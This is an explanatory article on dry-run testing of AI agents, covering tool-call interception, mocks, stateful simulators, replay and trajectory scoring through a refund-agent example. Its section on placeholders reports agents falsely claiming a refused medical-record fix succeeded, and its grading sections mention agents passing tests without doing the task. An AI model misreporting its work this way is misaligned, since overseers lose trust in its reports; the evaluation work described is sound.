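# Dry-run testing of AI agents with simulated tool calls before production deployment

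## What is a dry run of an AI agent?

A dry run of an AI agent is a test in which the agent works through a task as it would in production, while the software around it records the calls that would change something without executing them on live systems. Developers use it before release to find out what the agent would have done, for instance which customers it would have paid and how much. The phrase is older than software and appears to come from American fire departments, whose crews practised call-outs without pumping water.

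An AI agent here means a large language model together with a program that lets the model's output trigger actions in other software. This program, often called a harness, passes the model's text to databases, payment systems or email servers and brings back the results. Anthropic's testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together, which is also true of a dry run.

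### How an agent acts

The model has no direct access to the software it works with. It "never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, which describes a loop for tools that run on the developer's side:

1. The developer's program sends the model a task and a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts.
2. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, which is a structured request made of a tool name and arguments.
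3. The program reads the call, performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The program sends the longer conversation back to the model, which produces another call or a final answer. The loop ends when the model makes no further call.

A dry run changes step 3. The model receives a description of each tool and whatever the program returns, but never the tool's code. So the program can skip the operation and return a fixed placeholder or an invented result, and the rest of the loop runs as before.

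Take an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. A customer writes that the mug in order 1042 arrived broken. The order holds a $60 kettle and a $25 mug. The agent has three tools: get_order looks up an order, issue_refund pays money back and send_email writes to the customer. It also has one rule, that any refund above $50 needs a human's approval. A call to the second tool might look like this:

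```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": 1042, "item": "mug", "amount": 25}
}
```

Handled correctly, the case takes three calls:

```
get_order(1042)
issue_refund(1042, mug, 25)
send_email(customer, "We have refunded $25 for your broken mug.")
```

This ordered record of tools and arguments is the call log. The trajectory is the full record of the run, which also includes the messages, the tool responses and as much of the model's reasoning as the developer can see. If the call log shows a $60 refund for the kettle, a reviewer can tell from it that the agent chose the wrong item and broke the $50 rule. To learn why, the reviewer needs the trajectory, which shows whether the customer's message was ambiguous or get_order returned the items under confusing names. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many agent failures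 are visible only in the trajectory.

A dry run produces a call log and a trajectory, which are both distinct from the outcome. Anthropic defines the outcome as the final state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent can announce that it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. When the program holds back a call during a dry run, there is no outcome to inspect. A reviewer who sees a well-formed request to refund $25 has to infer that the money would have arrived.

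### Why agents are harder to test than chatbots

A side effect is a lasting change that a tool call makes outside the conversation. Anthropic's examples are sending an email, writing a file and updating a record, which a model can do only through a tool. In the refund case, get_order has no side effect, but issue_refund and send_email do. A tester can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times and discard the bad answers, but running the refund case ten times with live tools would pay out $250 for one mug and send the customer ten emails.

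The tester also can't predict the agent's behaviour by reading its code. In a conventional refund program, a programmer has written down the steps and the conditions for each, but an agent chooses each step based on the conversation so far. If get_order returns a note that the shop has already refunded the mug, the agent should no longer call issue_refund. A mistake can also spread through later steps and show up only at the end of a run, according to Huo and colleagues, who note that agents fixing issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps.

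An agent's behavior also depends on chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and in normal use the system draws one of the likely pieces at random. A setting called temperature controls how widely it draws, and at temperature zero the system always takes the most probable piece. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports that this removes the explicit random draw but does not guarantee that a deployed agent will follow the same trajectory twice. A small difference in generated text can lead to a different tool call, which the paper notes can lead to a different refund decision.

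In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much agents vary between runs of the same task. Six models each ran 19 tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. The temperature was 1.0, the default for most providers.

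Yagubyan scored the runs in two ways. The first score compares the order of tools in a pair of runs, ignoring the arguments:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance between the two sequences ÷ length of the longer sequence)

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. If one refund run makes all three calls and another leaves out the email, the distance is 1. Dividing that by the 3 calls in the longer run and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of about 0.67. The second score compares the arguments at each step by dividing the number of values the two calls share by the number of distinct values in either. If one run refunds $25 for the mug and the other refunds $85, the calls share the order number and the item but not the amount, so they share two of four values and score 0.5.

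Across the whole experiment, the average score was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. When two runs of the same task diverged, they did so within the first two calls 60% of the time. Argument scores were lower for vague requests (0.52) than for clearly specified tasks (0.72).

Yagubyan considers the variation in arguments mostly harmless. Conditions with stable tool order produced correct results 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% for those with less stable order, while the stability of arguments did not predict correctness. Much of the variation in arguments was in details such as date format or search wording. This is less reassuring for a tool that moves money than for a calendar assistant. Two refund runs can call the same tools in the same order, and so score a perfect 1 for order stability, but pay amounts that differ by $60.

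The models in that experiment, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, but newer ones still give inconsistent results. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions and found that results changed between repeats on 18.0% of tasks for the steadiest model, GPT-Sol, and on 46.0% for Sonnet. The 50 tasks came from a larger set of 87 and included more unstable tasks than expected from a random draw. In separate five-run trials on all 87, Sonnet's results varied on 25.3% of tasks. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time, so a single run could have counted the other 12 as successes even though they were unreliable. One clean dry run of order 1042 is therefore weak evidence about the next one.

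An agent can also reach the same result by different routes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes outcome consistency, whether repeated attempts all succeed or all fail, from trajectory consistency, whether they take similar paths. Varying paths make compliance audits harder and change how a run can fail. For example, an agent that emails the customer before issuing a refund usually gets the same result as one that emails afterwards, but if the refund then fails, the shop has promised money it did not send.

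### Dry runs in older software

Programmers used a form of dry run decades before language models. Feldman (1978), in *Make*, described a Bell Laboratories program that rebuilds software after its source files change. Its -n option, "No execute mode", printed the commands that make would issue without executing them. The current version of GNU make still has the option, also named --dry-run, which according to the manual executes none of the commands "except in certain circumstances".

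The developers of rsync, a program that synchronises files between machines, hold dry runs to a stricter standard. They recommend a dry run before anyone uses the --delete option, which removes files from the destination that are no longer in the source. They expect the dry run's itemised list of changes to match the real run's list exactly, and they count any mismatch as a bug unless deliberate trickery or a failed system call caused it.

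Terraform is a program that sets up servers and other infrastructure from a written description. Its plan command reads the current state of the remote systems, compares it with the description and proposes changes without making them, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. HashiCorp warns that the eventual effect can differ from an earlier plan because someone else may alter the systems in the meantime, and it tells users to check the final plan again before applying it.

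These previews do fall short in practice. Agent-First CLI's *Faithful Dry Run*, a set of design advice for command-line programs that agents operate, says a dry run should show "exactly what the real run will do, minus the side effects". It then lists cases where previews fail to do this. An rsync preview can include files that the real run will lack permission to write, because the permission check happens only during the write. Terraform plans have sometimes left out changes that plug-ins worked out only when the user applied the plan. The page recommends sending the dry run and the real run through the same code, with a single guard around the lines that write to disk or contact other systems, because two separate code paths will drift apart.

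The advice carries over to agents quite well. A dry run of the refund agent should use the same model, instructions and tool descriptions as the live version, and differ only in what happens to the calls. However, the standard of an exact match does not carry over. Programs such as make and rsync are mostly deterministic, so the same files and settings produce the same list of changes, which the program can work out and print without making them. The refund agent can't list its calls in advance because it chooses its third call only after it receives a response to the second.

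Suppose that in production the payment system rejects the refund because the customer's card has expired. A good agent would then explain the problem or pass the case to a colleague. In a dry run that answers issue_refund with a success message, the same agent sends an email announcing the refund. The two logs differ because the simulated response was plausible but didn't match the real one, and neither the agent nor the test program has a bug in the sense that rsync's developers mean. Random variation can also make the logs differ, even when every tool response is identical. An agent's dry run therefore shows one course that the agent could take, whereas rsync's shows the course that the program will take.

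### Policy tests and live approval

Some companies use "dry run" for a test in which the agent's actions are real. PolicyLayer's *What is a Policy Dry Run?* describes a mode of the company's product, which checks agents' tool calls against permission rules. To test the rules, this mode evaluates each one and logs the decision, but lets every call through. If the shop wrote its $50 limit as such a rule and the agent issued an $85 refund, the log would show that the rule applied, but the customer would still receive $85. PolicyLayer recommends the mode to teams whose agents already run without controls and who want to add some without blocking legitimate work. It offers no protection for an agent that has never touched a live system.

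ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* documents a software library that supports both dry runs of an agent and checks of recorded calls. In dry-run mode, the library evaluates the permission rules but executes no tool, and returns a placeholder containing the tool's name and arguments. Its simulate function checks a list of previously recorded calls against a set of rules. This can show that a new rule would have blocked last week's $85 refund, but because no model runs during the check, it cannot show what the agent would have tried next.

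Human approval of live calls resembles a dry run for a different reason, because a person sees the proposed call before anything happens. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* directs developers who need this kind of approval to write their own loop instead of using the automatic one, so that their code can pause before it executes a call. Terraform's apply command similarly generates a new plan by default and asks the user to approve it. Once the person agrees, though, the call takes effect, for example by moving money or changing servers, and the agent receives the tool's real response. Approval is a control on an agent already at work, and it takes up someone's time for as long as the agent is in use.

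The refund agent's $50 rule is a control of this kind that applies only to large payments. A dry run can test whether the agent follows it. The tester changes the case so that the kettle also arrived broken, which raises the refund to $85, then checks the log for an issue_refund call that the agent made without first referring the case to a person. Nobody has to approve anything during the test, and the shop loses no money if the agent breaks the rule.

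## How are tool calls intercepted, and what does the agent get back?

A program between the model and the tools intercepts the calls. Developers usually call it a wrapper when it surrounds individual tools and a gateway when all traffic to the tools passes through it. The program sends the agent a substitute for the real result, and that substitute affects how long the log continues to resemble one from production. For example, a refund agent that receives a plausible order can go on to call the refund tool, whereas one that receives an empty reply may stop after the order lookup.

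### The wrapper

Some agent frameworks have a built-in place for this program. Google Cloud documents a function that runs before each tool call. If the function returns nothing, the tool runs as usual. If it returns a set of named values, the framework skips the tool and passes those values to the model as the tool's result.

In a dry run the wrapper typically does four things with a call:

1. It checks the call against the tool's schema, the formal description of the arguments the tool accepts.
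2. It writes the call to the log.
3. It decides whether the tool may run.
4. It returns the real result or a substitute to the model.

Unless a dry run first checks each tool call, it can accept one that production would reject. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated environment in which agents try out tool calls before making them for real. Fixed rules check that the tool exists, that no arguments are missing or extra, and that each value has the right type. A refund call with the amount "twenty-five" would fail because the tool expects a number. Other mistakes fit the schema, so the rules miss them. For example, a stock-price tool may expect a ticker such as AAPL, but "Apple Inc." would pass the type check because it is also text. Gecko uses a second language model to check for these mistakes. In a test, the three models tried in this role caught between 63% and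 71% of them, while the fixed rules caught every schema error.

The log entry for the refund might look like this:

```json
{
  "step": 2,
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:15:08Z",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": 1042, "item": "mug", "amount": 25},
  "executed": false
}
```

The wrapper can only record calls that pass through it. In *agent-shadow-mode*, Katta describes a small record-only library written after an agent with a faulty loop sent 140 emails in 12 minutes, and warns that it misses any call a program makes directly to a tool. For example, if the shop's own code closes the support ticket after the agent finishes, it will still close a real ticket during the test. Giving the test program no live passwords or payment keys is a sensible second safeguard.

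### Telling reads from writes

If the wrapper blocks every call, the agent works without information, so many dry runs let some tools execute. For the refund agent, a developer can set the permissions by hand, allowing get_order and blocking issue_refund and send_email, but with hundreds of tools the wrapper needs a general rule.

Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tested 19 models in a simulated company with ten business systems, including Salesforce for customer records and Zendesk for support tickets. Their gateway passes reads and blocks everything else. It sorts calls as follows:

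- Many of the tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. It lets a tool declare that it only reads data. The gateway treats a tool without this declaration as a write.
- For ordinary web requests, the gateway goes by the method. GET and HEAD, which fetch data, are reads. All other methods are writes, apart from a few POST requests that the products use for searches.
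- For commands to Amazon's cloud platform, it looks at the name of the operation. Names that start with a verb such as "describe", "list" or "get" are reads.

The MCP declarations are reliable only if developers write them accurately. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post calls them hints and notes that a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete files. Many developers also leave them out. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry in July 2026 and found that 26.0% had no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled 195 servers at random and found that 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had none. One publisher supplies a large part of the tools in the larger count, which may explain some of the difference.

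The standard assumes that an unlabelled tool may change things. Blocking unlabelled tools for that reason protects live systems, but it could also block an unlabelled get_order and leave the refund agent with no order to work from. Blocking only the tools marked "destructive" would be far too lax, since only 3.1% of the tools in the July count declare a destructive operation. It would also let through emails to customers, because MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and an email is additive.

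Some tools both read and write, such as one that looks up a customer and creates a record if none exists. Katta's library can only block such a tool or run it whole. The developer has to split it in two or simulate it.

### Placeholders

The simplest substitute is a placeholder that has the same form for every call. A test that uses only placeholders, or returns nothing, is a record-only dry run. With ai-tool-guard in dry-run mode around all three of the shop's tools, the refund case begins like this:

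```
get_order(1042)
  -> {"dryRun": true, "toolName": "get_order", "args": {"order_id": 1042}}
```

A reviewer can see from this first call that the agent chose the right tool and copied the order number correctly. But the reply only repeats what the agent sent, so the agent now has no prices. It might ask the customer what the mug cost, guess an amount, look up the order again or give up. None of these shows what it would do if it knew the price, so the reviewer can learn little about the refund from the log after the first step. The word "dryRun" also reveals to the agent that this is a test.

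Katta also notes that when an agent bases its decisions on tool results, the log will not match what the agent would do with real ones. Placeholders suit agents whose calls don't depend on one another, such as one that reads an incoming message and files it under a category with a single call.

A wrapper can instead refuse a write with an error. In most of their tasks, Sadon and colleagues answered a blocked write with an error saying the environment was read-only and nothing had changed. In a few, they returned the real product's success message. A refusal tests whether the agent reports failure honestly. One task asked the agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic it had done so. The gateway refused the correction, but in 10 of 57 runs the agent told the clinic the record was up to date. A tester who wants to see the refund agent's normal confirmation email needs to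 return the success message, because an honest agent will not send that email after a refusal.

### Fixed mocks

A fixed mock is a realistic result that a developer writes in advance. For order 1042, it would list both items with their prices, which is enough for the agent to work out the refund. A test that gives the agent plausible results is a simulated dry run. Yagubyan's consistency experiment used ten tools that returned fixed mocks, including a contact list, a calendar and a weather report.

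The developer has to foresee which calls the agent will make. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that a prepared list of replies is not enough if the agent makes different calls, and that the test needs an explicit rule for calls that match nothing on the list. Suppose the agent mistypes the order number and calls get_order(1024). A mock that doesn't check the number still returns the kettle and the mug, and the agent carries on as if it had made no mistake. A stricter mock returns "order not found", which gives the agent a chance to correct itself.

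*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports several faults of this kind in its own simulated environment. Every portfolio reference returned the same plausible figures, so an agent could not notice that it had looked up the wrong one. A search in an unsupported syntax returned an empty list instead of an error, as if nobody matched. When an agent misspelled a field name, the simulator ignored the filter and returned the whole database. A broadened search always returned the fifty most compliant records, which kept the agent away from the cases it was most likely to mishandle. The researchers found this last fault by looking for ways the simulator might be keeping the agent from making mistakes, since no failing test had revealed it. They threw out 51 pilot runs in all.

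### Replayed recordings

If an earlier run with real tools was recorded, the wrapper can return the recorded results. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) built a system that records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. On replay, the developer chooses which of these to run again and which to serve from the record. To dry-run a new model, the developer would run the model live and serve the tool results from the record.

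Chronicle finds a recorded result by the tool's name and the call's position. The first call to get_order receives the first recorded result for get_order, and the second call receives the second. If the agent calls the tool more or fewer times than in the recording, the replay stops with an error. Chronicle does not detect a different order of calls if the number is the same. It also does not compare arguments, so a request for order 1024 could receive the recording of order 1042.

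A recording also can't test the code of the tool it replaces. In one of the six incidents that Chawla and Koul reconstructed, a tool took the refund amount from the order number, so a refund for order 1042 would be $1,042. When everything was replayed from the recording, the test failed both the faulty tool and the repaired one, because neither ran. To tell them apart, the researchers replayed the first model call from the recording but ran the tool. For such a test, they advise running a tool that can do damage in a sandbox.

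*Firefly* (2026) matches the agent's calls to recordings by content. If a call is identical to a recorded one, the agent receives the recorded result. If no recorded call is similar, the agent receives an error. When a recorded call is similar but not identical, a language model returns the recording if the two calls mean the same thing, adapts it if they differ in a small detail such as the requested file format, and otherwise rejects the call.

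This works best for an agent that stays close to the recorded path. In *Firefly*'s evaluation, 75.8% of the calls in successful runs exactly matched the expected ones, while 66.8% of those in failed runs differed substantially from them. An agent that takes an unexpected route, good or bad, will therefore tend to get errors that the real tool might not have returned.

### Live reads with blocked writes

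The wrapper can also let tools that read data run on the live system and block only those that write it. Macha's *Agent Simulations* documents this arrangement for customer-support agents. The software starts a new conversation for each past support ticket. Searches and order lookups go to the customer's real systems, while replies, tags and status changes get an invented success message. The agent sees real orders with their oddities, and nobody has to write mock data, but the lookups count towards the live systems' usage limits.

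The drawback is that an order system normally returns the current state of an order, even if the ticket is a week old. Suppose a colleague refunded the mug on the day the customer wrote in. When the developer replays the ticket, get_order shows the mug as already refunded, and a careful agent declines to pay again. A reviewer who expects a $25 refund might mark this as a failure, although the agent was right about the data it saw. Macha's documentation gives almost the same example and states that the mode does not guarantee parity with production. A developer can avoid the problem by testing on tickets that have just arrived, or by saving a copy of each order along with its ticket.

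Live reads also conflict with invented success messages. Mockbird's *A sandbox API for AI agents* shows this with JSONPlaceholder, a public practice service that only pretends to save data. A request to create a record returns a new record with the number 101, but a request to read record 101 returns "not found". The same can happen to a refund agent that checks its work:

```
get_order(1042)              -> mug: $25, not refunded   (live)
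issue_refund(1042, mug, 25)  -> success                  (invented)
get_order(1042)              -> mug: $25, not refunded   (live)
issue_refund(1042, mug, 25)  -> success                  (invented)
```

The log seems to show an agent refunding one mug twice. In production, the second lookup would probably have shown the first refund, and the agent would have stopped there. The test caused the second refund, and only because the agent was careful enough to check; an agent that never checks would have issued just one.

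### The tool's own preview mode

A few tools can work out the effect of a call without carrying it out, and a wrapper can switch an agent's calls to that mode. For example, Terraform, a program for setting up servers, can save a plan as a file and later carry out exactly those changes, according to HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*. The agent then gets a result that the real tool computed from real data, and a person can approve the saved plan before it runs.

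Previews differ in how much they check. Kubernetes runs software across many machines, and people control it with a program called kubectl. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that kubectl's original dry run ran on the user's computer and never contacted the server, so it missed every check that only the server performs, such as those on certain names. The newer version sends the request to the server, which fills in default values and applies its checks but does not save the result. Knative, a project that runs on top of Kubernetes, notes that even this version starts no programs and contacts no external systems, so a configuration can pass the preview and still fail because a file it needs is missing from one of those systems.

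The preview itself must also have no side effects. Before Kubernetes saves anything, components called admission controllers inspect the request, and some of them also change other records. A quota controller, for example, uses the values in the request to update the remaining capacity. *KEP-576*, the feature's design document, therefore has the server notify these controllers when a request is a dry run.

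If the shop's payment provider offered a preview mode, issue_refund could, without moving any money, report that the card had expired. But the preview wouldn't save any changes, so the next get_order call would still show the mug as unrefunded.

### Simulators that remember

To make later reads agree with earlier writes, the test needs a store that both kinds of tool use. A developer can write one for the refund agent in a few lines of Python:

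```python
orders = {1042: {"kettle": 60, "mug": 25}}
refunds = {}

def get_order(order_id):
    if order_id not in orders:
        return {"error": "order not found"}
    return {"items": orders[order_id],
            "refunded": refunds.get(order_id, {})}

def issue_refund(order_id, item, amount):
    if item not in orders.get(order_id, {}):
        return {"error": "no such item in this order"}
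    if item in refunds.get(order_id, {}):
        return {"error": "item already refunded"}
    refunds.setdefault(order_id, {})[item] = amount
    return {"status": "refunded", "amount": amount}
```

The refund case can now run to the end, even with an agent that checks its work:

```
get_order(1042)              -> kettle: $60, mug: $25; refunded: none
issue_refund(1042, mug, 25)  -> refunded, $25
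get_order(1042)              -> kettle: $60, mug: $25; refunded: mug, $25
send_email(customer, "We have refunded $25 for your broken mug.")
  -> sent
```

The reviewer learns which item the agent chose, how much it paid, and that it wrote to the customer only after confirming the refund. The tool for sending email can return a plain confirmation, because no other tool reads the sent messages. UiPath's *Configuring simulations for agent tools* describes a similar choice between a simulated and a real call for each tool.

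*Designing for Doubt* (2026) used a simulator of this type to test agents that pay staff bonuses. The simulator's payment ledger starts empty, each bonus adds an entry, and later status checks read the same ledger. The scenarios use only employees who exist in the simulated records, so no call fails because of an unknown name.

Every rule in the simulator is a guess about how the real system behaves. For example, the code above rejects a second refund for the same item. If the real payment system accepts one, the test has a safeguard that production lacks. The log still contains the attempted second refund, so the reviewer should count the attempt and not rely on the error message.

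Writing such code for hundreds of tools takes a lot of work, so *MCP-Persona* (2026) uses a language model to write it. The generated Python programs load and save records between calls, check that a record exists before changing it (for example, that a calendar exists before adding an event to it), and return errors when a call should fail.

### A language model as the tool

The most flexible tool simulator is a language model that answers each call directly. Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation* describes one such simulator. The developer supplies the tool's description, its output format and a starting state in plain words, such as "Order 1042 contains a $60 kettle and a $25 mug. No refunds so far." When the agent calls the tool, the software doesn't run the tool's code. It puts the developer's information, the call's arguments and the history of earlier calls into a prompt, and the model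 writes a reply in the required format.

The model that simulates the tools can answer requests that nobody foresaw, but it has no database to keep its answers consistent. In Strands, two tools share a history only if the developer links them. If get_order and issue_refund are not linked, get_order may still show a mug as unrefunded after issue_refund has refunded it. Strands also keeps only the latest 20 calls by default, so the refund could drop out of the history during a long test.

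*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) calls invented records the dominant failure of simulators that rely on a prompt alone. The simulating model may mention an account that does not exist, and the agent then relies on it for the rest of the conversation. To prevent this, the paper keeps an explicit record of the simulated world. A fact is in the record after step t only if it was there at the start or a tool call with write permission created it by step t. For example, a second refund on order 1042 can't appear unless the agent issued it. However, the models get this rule as a prompt instruction, which they may fail to follow, whereas a coded simulator follows its rules every time.

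Gecko also keeps a running description of the task. After each call, a helper model updates it, for example from "apples in cart: 3" to "apples in cart: 2", and the simulator reads the new version before it answers the next call.

The digital bank Nubank tested its customer-service agents without any such central record. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes a simulator in which the language model that plays the customer also answers the agent's tool calls. The simulator starts with part of the customer's data and a plan for how the data should change during the conversation. It takes its consistency rules from a model of how the tools relate to one another. One rule is that a record the agent reads twice must not change unless something happened in between.

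Simulated replies also need to be consistent across repeated tests, because two runs are hard to compare if the same lookup returns a $25 mug in one and a $30 mug in the other. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) gives the simulator its earlier calls and replies from all attempts at a task. Sixteen attempts with ten calls each produce at most 160 entries, few enough to fit in the prompt. The simulator should reuse a reply only when the tool, arguments and state all match. If it ignored the state, a lookup of order 1042 after the refund would return the order as it was before the refund.

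### Resets and injected errors

A simulator that stores writes must discard them before the next run, or the second test of order 1042 would begin with the mug already refunded. Gecko starts each attempt from the same saved copy of the state, and Mockbird, which hosts simulated web services, can restore a saved set of records between runs.

Developers also add errors on purpose to test how the agent handles failure. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulates 281 customer-support tools with configurable failures. In *VISTA* (2026), a simulated tool for rescheduling deliveries looks up invented account and order records, then randomly returns success, partial success or a realistic error. Mockbird lets the tester force a particular error code, make about half of all requests fail, or delay a reply by two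 seconds.

The tester must also decide whether a write that returns an error still takes effect. When Mockbird returns a random error for a write, it never applies the write, so the agent can safely retry until one succeeds. A real payment system may send the money and then lose the connection before it replies. To test for this, the simulator should record the $25 refund, return a timeout to the agent and accept a second refund if the agent sends one. A careful agent would avoid refunding the mug twice by calling get_order before it retries.

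## How is a log of intended calls judged?

After a dry run, the tester must decide from the call log whether the agent would have handled the case correctly. A person can read the log of one refund, but a shop that runs fifty cases ten times each, to allow for variation between runs, has 500 logs, so software has to do most of the checking. Checking usually starts with a reference trajectory, a sequence of calls that someone has written down in advance as correct.

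### Comparing the log with a reference trajectory

For the broken mug in order 1042, the reference trajectory is:

```
get_order(1042)
issue_refund(1042, mug, 25)
send_email(customer)
```

It omits the text of the email because the wording varies from run to run. Suppose the agent logs these calls instead:

```
get_order(1042)
send_email(customer)
issue_refund(1042, mug, 85)
```

The agent wrote to the customer before paying, refunded the price of the whole order for one mug, and broke the $50 rule.

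Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines five scores for comparing a log with a reference:

- **Exact match** is 1 if the log contains the same calls in the same order, with none added or missing. Otherwise it is 0.
- **In-order match** is 1 if the log contains every reference call in the right order. Extra calls are allowed.
- **Any-order match** is 1 if the log contains every reference call in any order. Extra calls are allowed here too.
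- **Precision** is the share of the agent's calls that also appear in the reference.
- **Recall** is the share of the reference calls that also appear in the log.

The scores depend on what counts as the same call. Here are the results for the log above:

| Score | Tool names only | Names and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| In-order match | 0 | 0 |
| Any-order match | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 1 | 2/3 |
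| Recall | 1 | 2/3 |

If the tester compares only tool names, the only error is the order, since the agent used the three expected tools and no others. If the tester also compares arguments, the $85 refund no longer matches, which leaves two matching calls out of three. The software library in LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* compares arguments by default, but a tester can loosen that setting.

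Each score can mislead. Exact match gives 0 to the run with the $85 refund, but also to a careful run that looks up the order again after issuing the refund. In-order match passes the careful run, but it also passes one that refunds the mug twice, because it allows extra calls. Any-order match has the same flaw and also passes a run that sends the email too early. Adding calls never lowers recall, even if the calls are harmful. Precision is 1 for an agent that looks up the order and then stops without issuing the refund.

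Precision can also miss the double refund. Google Cloud's formula counts the agent's calls that appear in the reference, and read literally, it counts both $25 refunds. That run would score 1 on every metric except exact match.

Precision and recall also give every call the same weight. A score of 2/3 could equally describe a run that paid the right amount but emailed the wrong customer. In *GISAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on mapping and geographic analysis, agents performed 68–83% of the required operations but got only 12–33% of the tasks exactly right. Models that performed more of the operations also solved more tasks, so this partial score was useful for ranking them, but it was a poor estimate of how many tasks they would complete.

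*Evaluation Criteria*, in the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), recommends exact match to check that an update has not changed established behaviour, and any-order match for cases such as five searches on one subject. LangChain also has a "subset" mode, which fails any log containing a call that is not in the reference. This mode would catch the $85 refund but would pass an agent that did nothing after the lookup.

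### Matching the arguments

A plain text comparison of arguments would treat these two calls as different:

```
issue_refund(order_id=1042, item="mug", amount=25)
issue_refund(amount=25, item="mug", order_id=1042)
```

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing syntax trees. A program breaks each call into a structure that holds the tool's name and each argument with its value. It then checks the name, whether the required arguments are present, and each argument's type and value. The order of the arguments and the spacing don't matter. *bfcl guide*, a walkthrough of the leaderboard, gives the example of a tool that finds hospitals, where a call must include a location as text and may include a radius as a whole number.

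Because the check does not execute the tool, it suits a dry run, and it allowed Patil and colleagues to cover thousands of functions. But a syntax tree can't show that "mug" and "the broken mug" refer to the same item. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) had a language model decide whether different arguments would do the same job.

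In a test on workplace tasks with simulated tools, the model Kimi-k2.5 scored an average of 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended steps but got only about 60% of the required calls right. These figures are rough because the same model wrote the tasks and simulated the tools. They suggest that an agent can follow the right procedure and still get the details wrong, and comparing only tool names would miss those errors.

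### When several paths are correct

The main objection to reference trajectories is that many tasks have more than one correct solution. *DynSTEER* (2026) argues that matching against a single path penalises legitimate alternatives. *EnvFactory* (2026) gives two examples: an agent can make independent lookups in either order, and it can request ten or twenty search results without affecting the answer.

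Anthropic describes a case from τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. Its model Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Whether that grade was a mistake depends on whose interests the test is meant to protect, since an airline might not want its agent to use loopholes.

Anthropic recommends grading the outcome instead of a fixed sequence of calls. A dry run has no real outcome, so the tester can instead write down only the requirements that matter. For the refund case, they might be:

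```
required:   get_order(1042)
            issue_refund(1042, mug, 25)
            send_email(customer)
order:      get_order before issue_refund
            issue_refund before send_email
forbidden:  issue_refund above $50 without approval
            a second issue_refund for the same item
```

The careful agent that looks up the order twice now passes. The agent that refunds the mug twice and the one that pays $85 both fail.

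The order rules here form a partial order, which fixes the sequence of some calls and leaves others free. *M^3-Bench* (2025) applies the idea to longer tasks by treating calls that don't depend on one another as unordered. It pairs each of the agent's calls with a reference call to the same tool, regardless of position in the run, so an agent that makes a wrong call and later corrects it can still get credit. This is reasonable for a search but not for a refund, because an agent that refunds $85 and then $25 would pay out both amounts in production.

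A tester can also list every acceptable path. According to *DetourBench* (2026), a method called CORE does this with hand-checked paths and scores each run for correctness, order, harmful calls and efficiency. *DetourBench* measures efficiency against the smallest number of actions that could complete the task. A refund agent that checks its work would score lower on that measure, so efficiency should not decide whether a payment agent passes.

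Rules for forbidden calls can catch harmful actions that a reference may not cover. AutoControl's *Agent Trajectory Evaluation* lets a tester list required and forbidden actions and set a maximum number of steps. The refund agent has to call issue_refund but must not use it to pay $85 without approval, so its rule has to check the amount as well as the tool name. Rules still miss mistakes that their authors did not think of.

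### Checking the simulated end state

If the simulator stores the agent's writes, the tester can ignore the path and look at what the store contains at the end. After a correct run, the small Python simulator for order 1042 holds this record of refunds:

```
{1042: {"mug": 25}}
```

After the faulty run it holds `{1042: {"mug": 85}}`, and the test fails.

*τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, made this kind of check widely known. It lists the database changes that a correct run should make. In one retail task, the only permitted change is the return of a particular item, refunded to a particular credit card, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent may look up any information along the way. *Counsel* (2026) values this check because it is objective and a program can perform it.

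The method misses everything that the final state does not record. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) lists efficiency and conversation quality among these omissions. In the refund case, the method would also miss that the agent sent an email before the payment or attempted a second refund that the simulator rejected.

An end-state check can pass an agent that changes nothing in the database. In one τ²-bench task, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent passed because the database had not changed and the test did not require a return.

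Developers therefore often combine checks. EnvFactory uses this formula to reward agents during training:

R = α · R_traj + (1 − α) · R_state − γ · P_length

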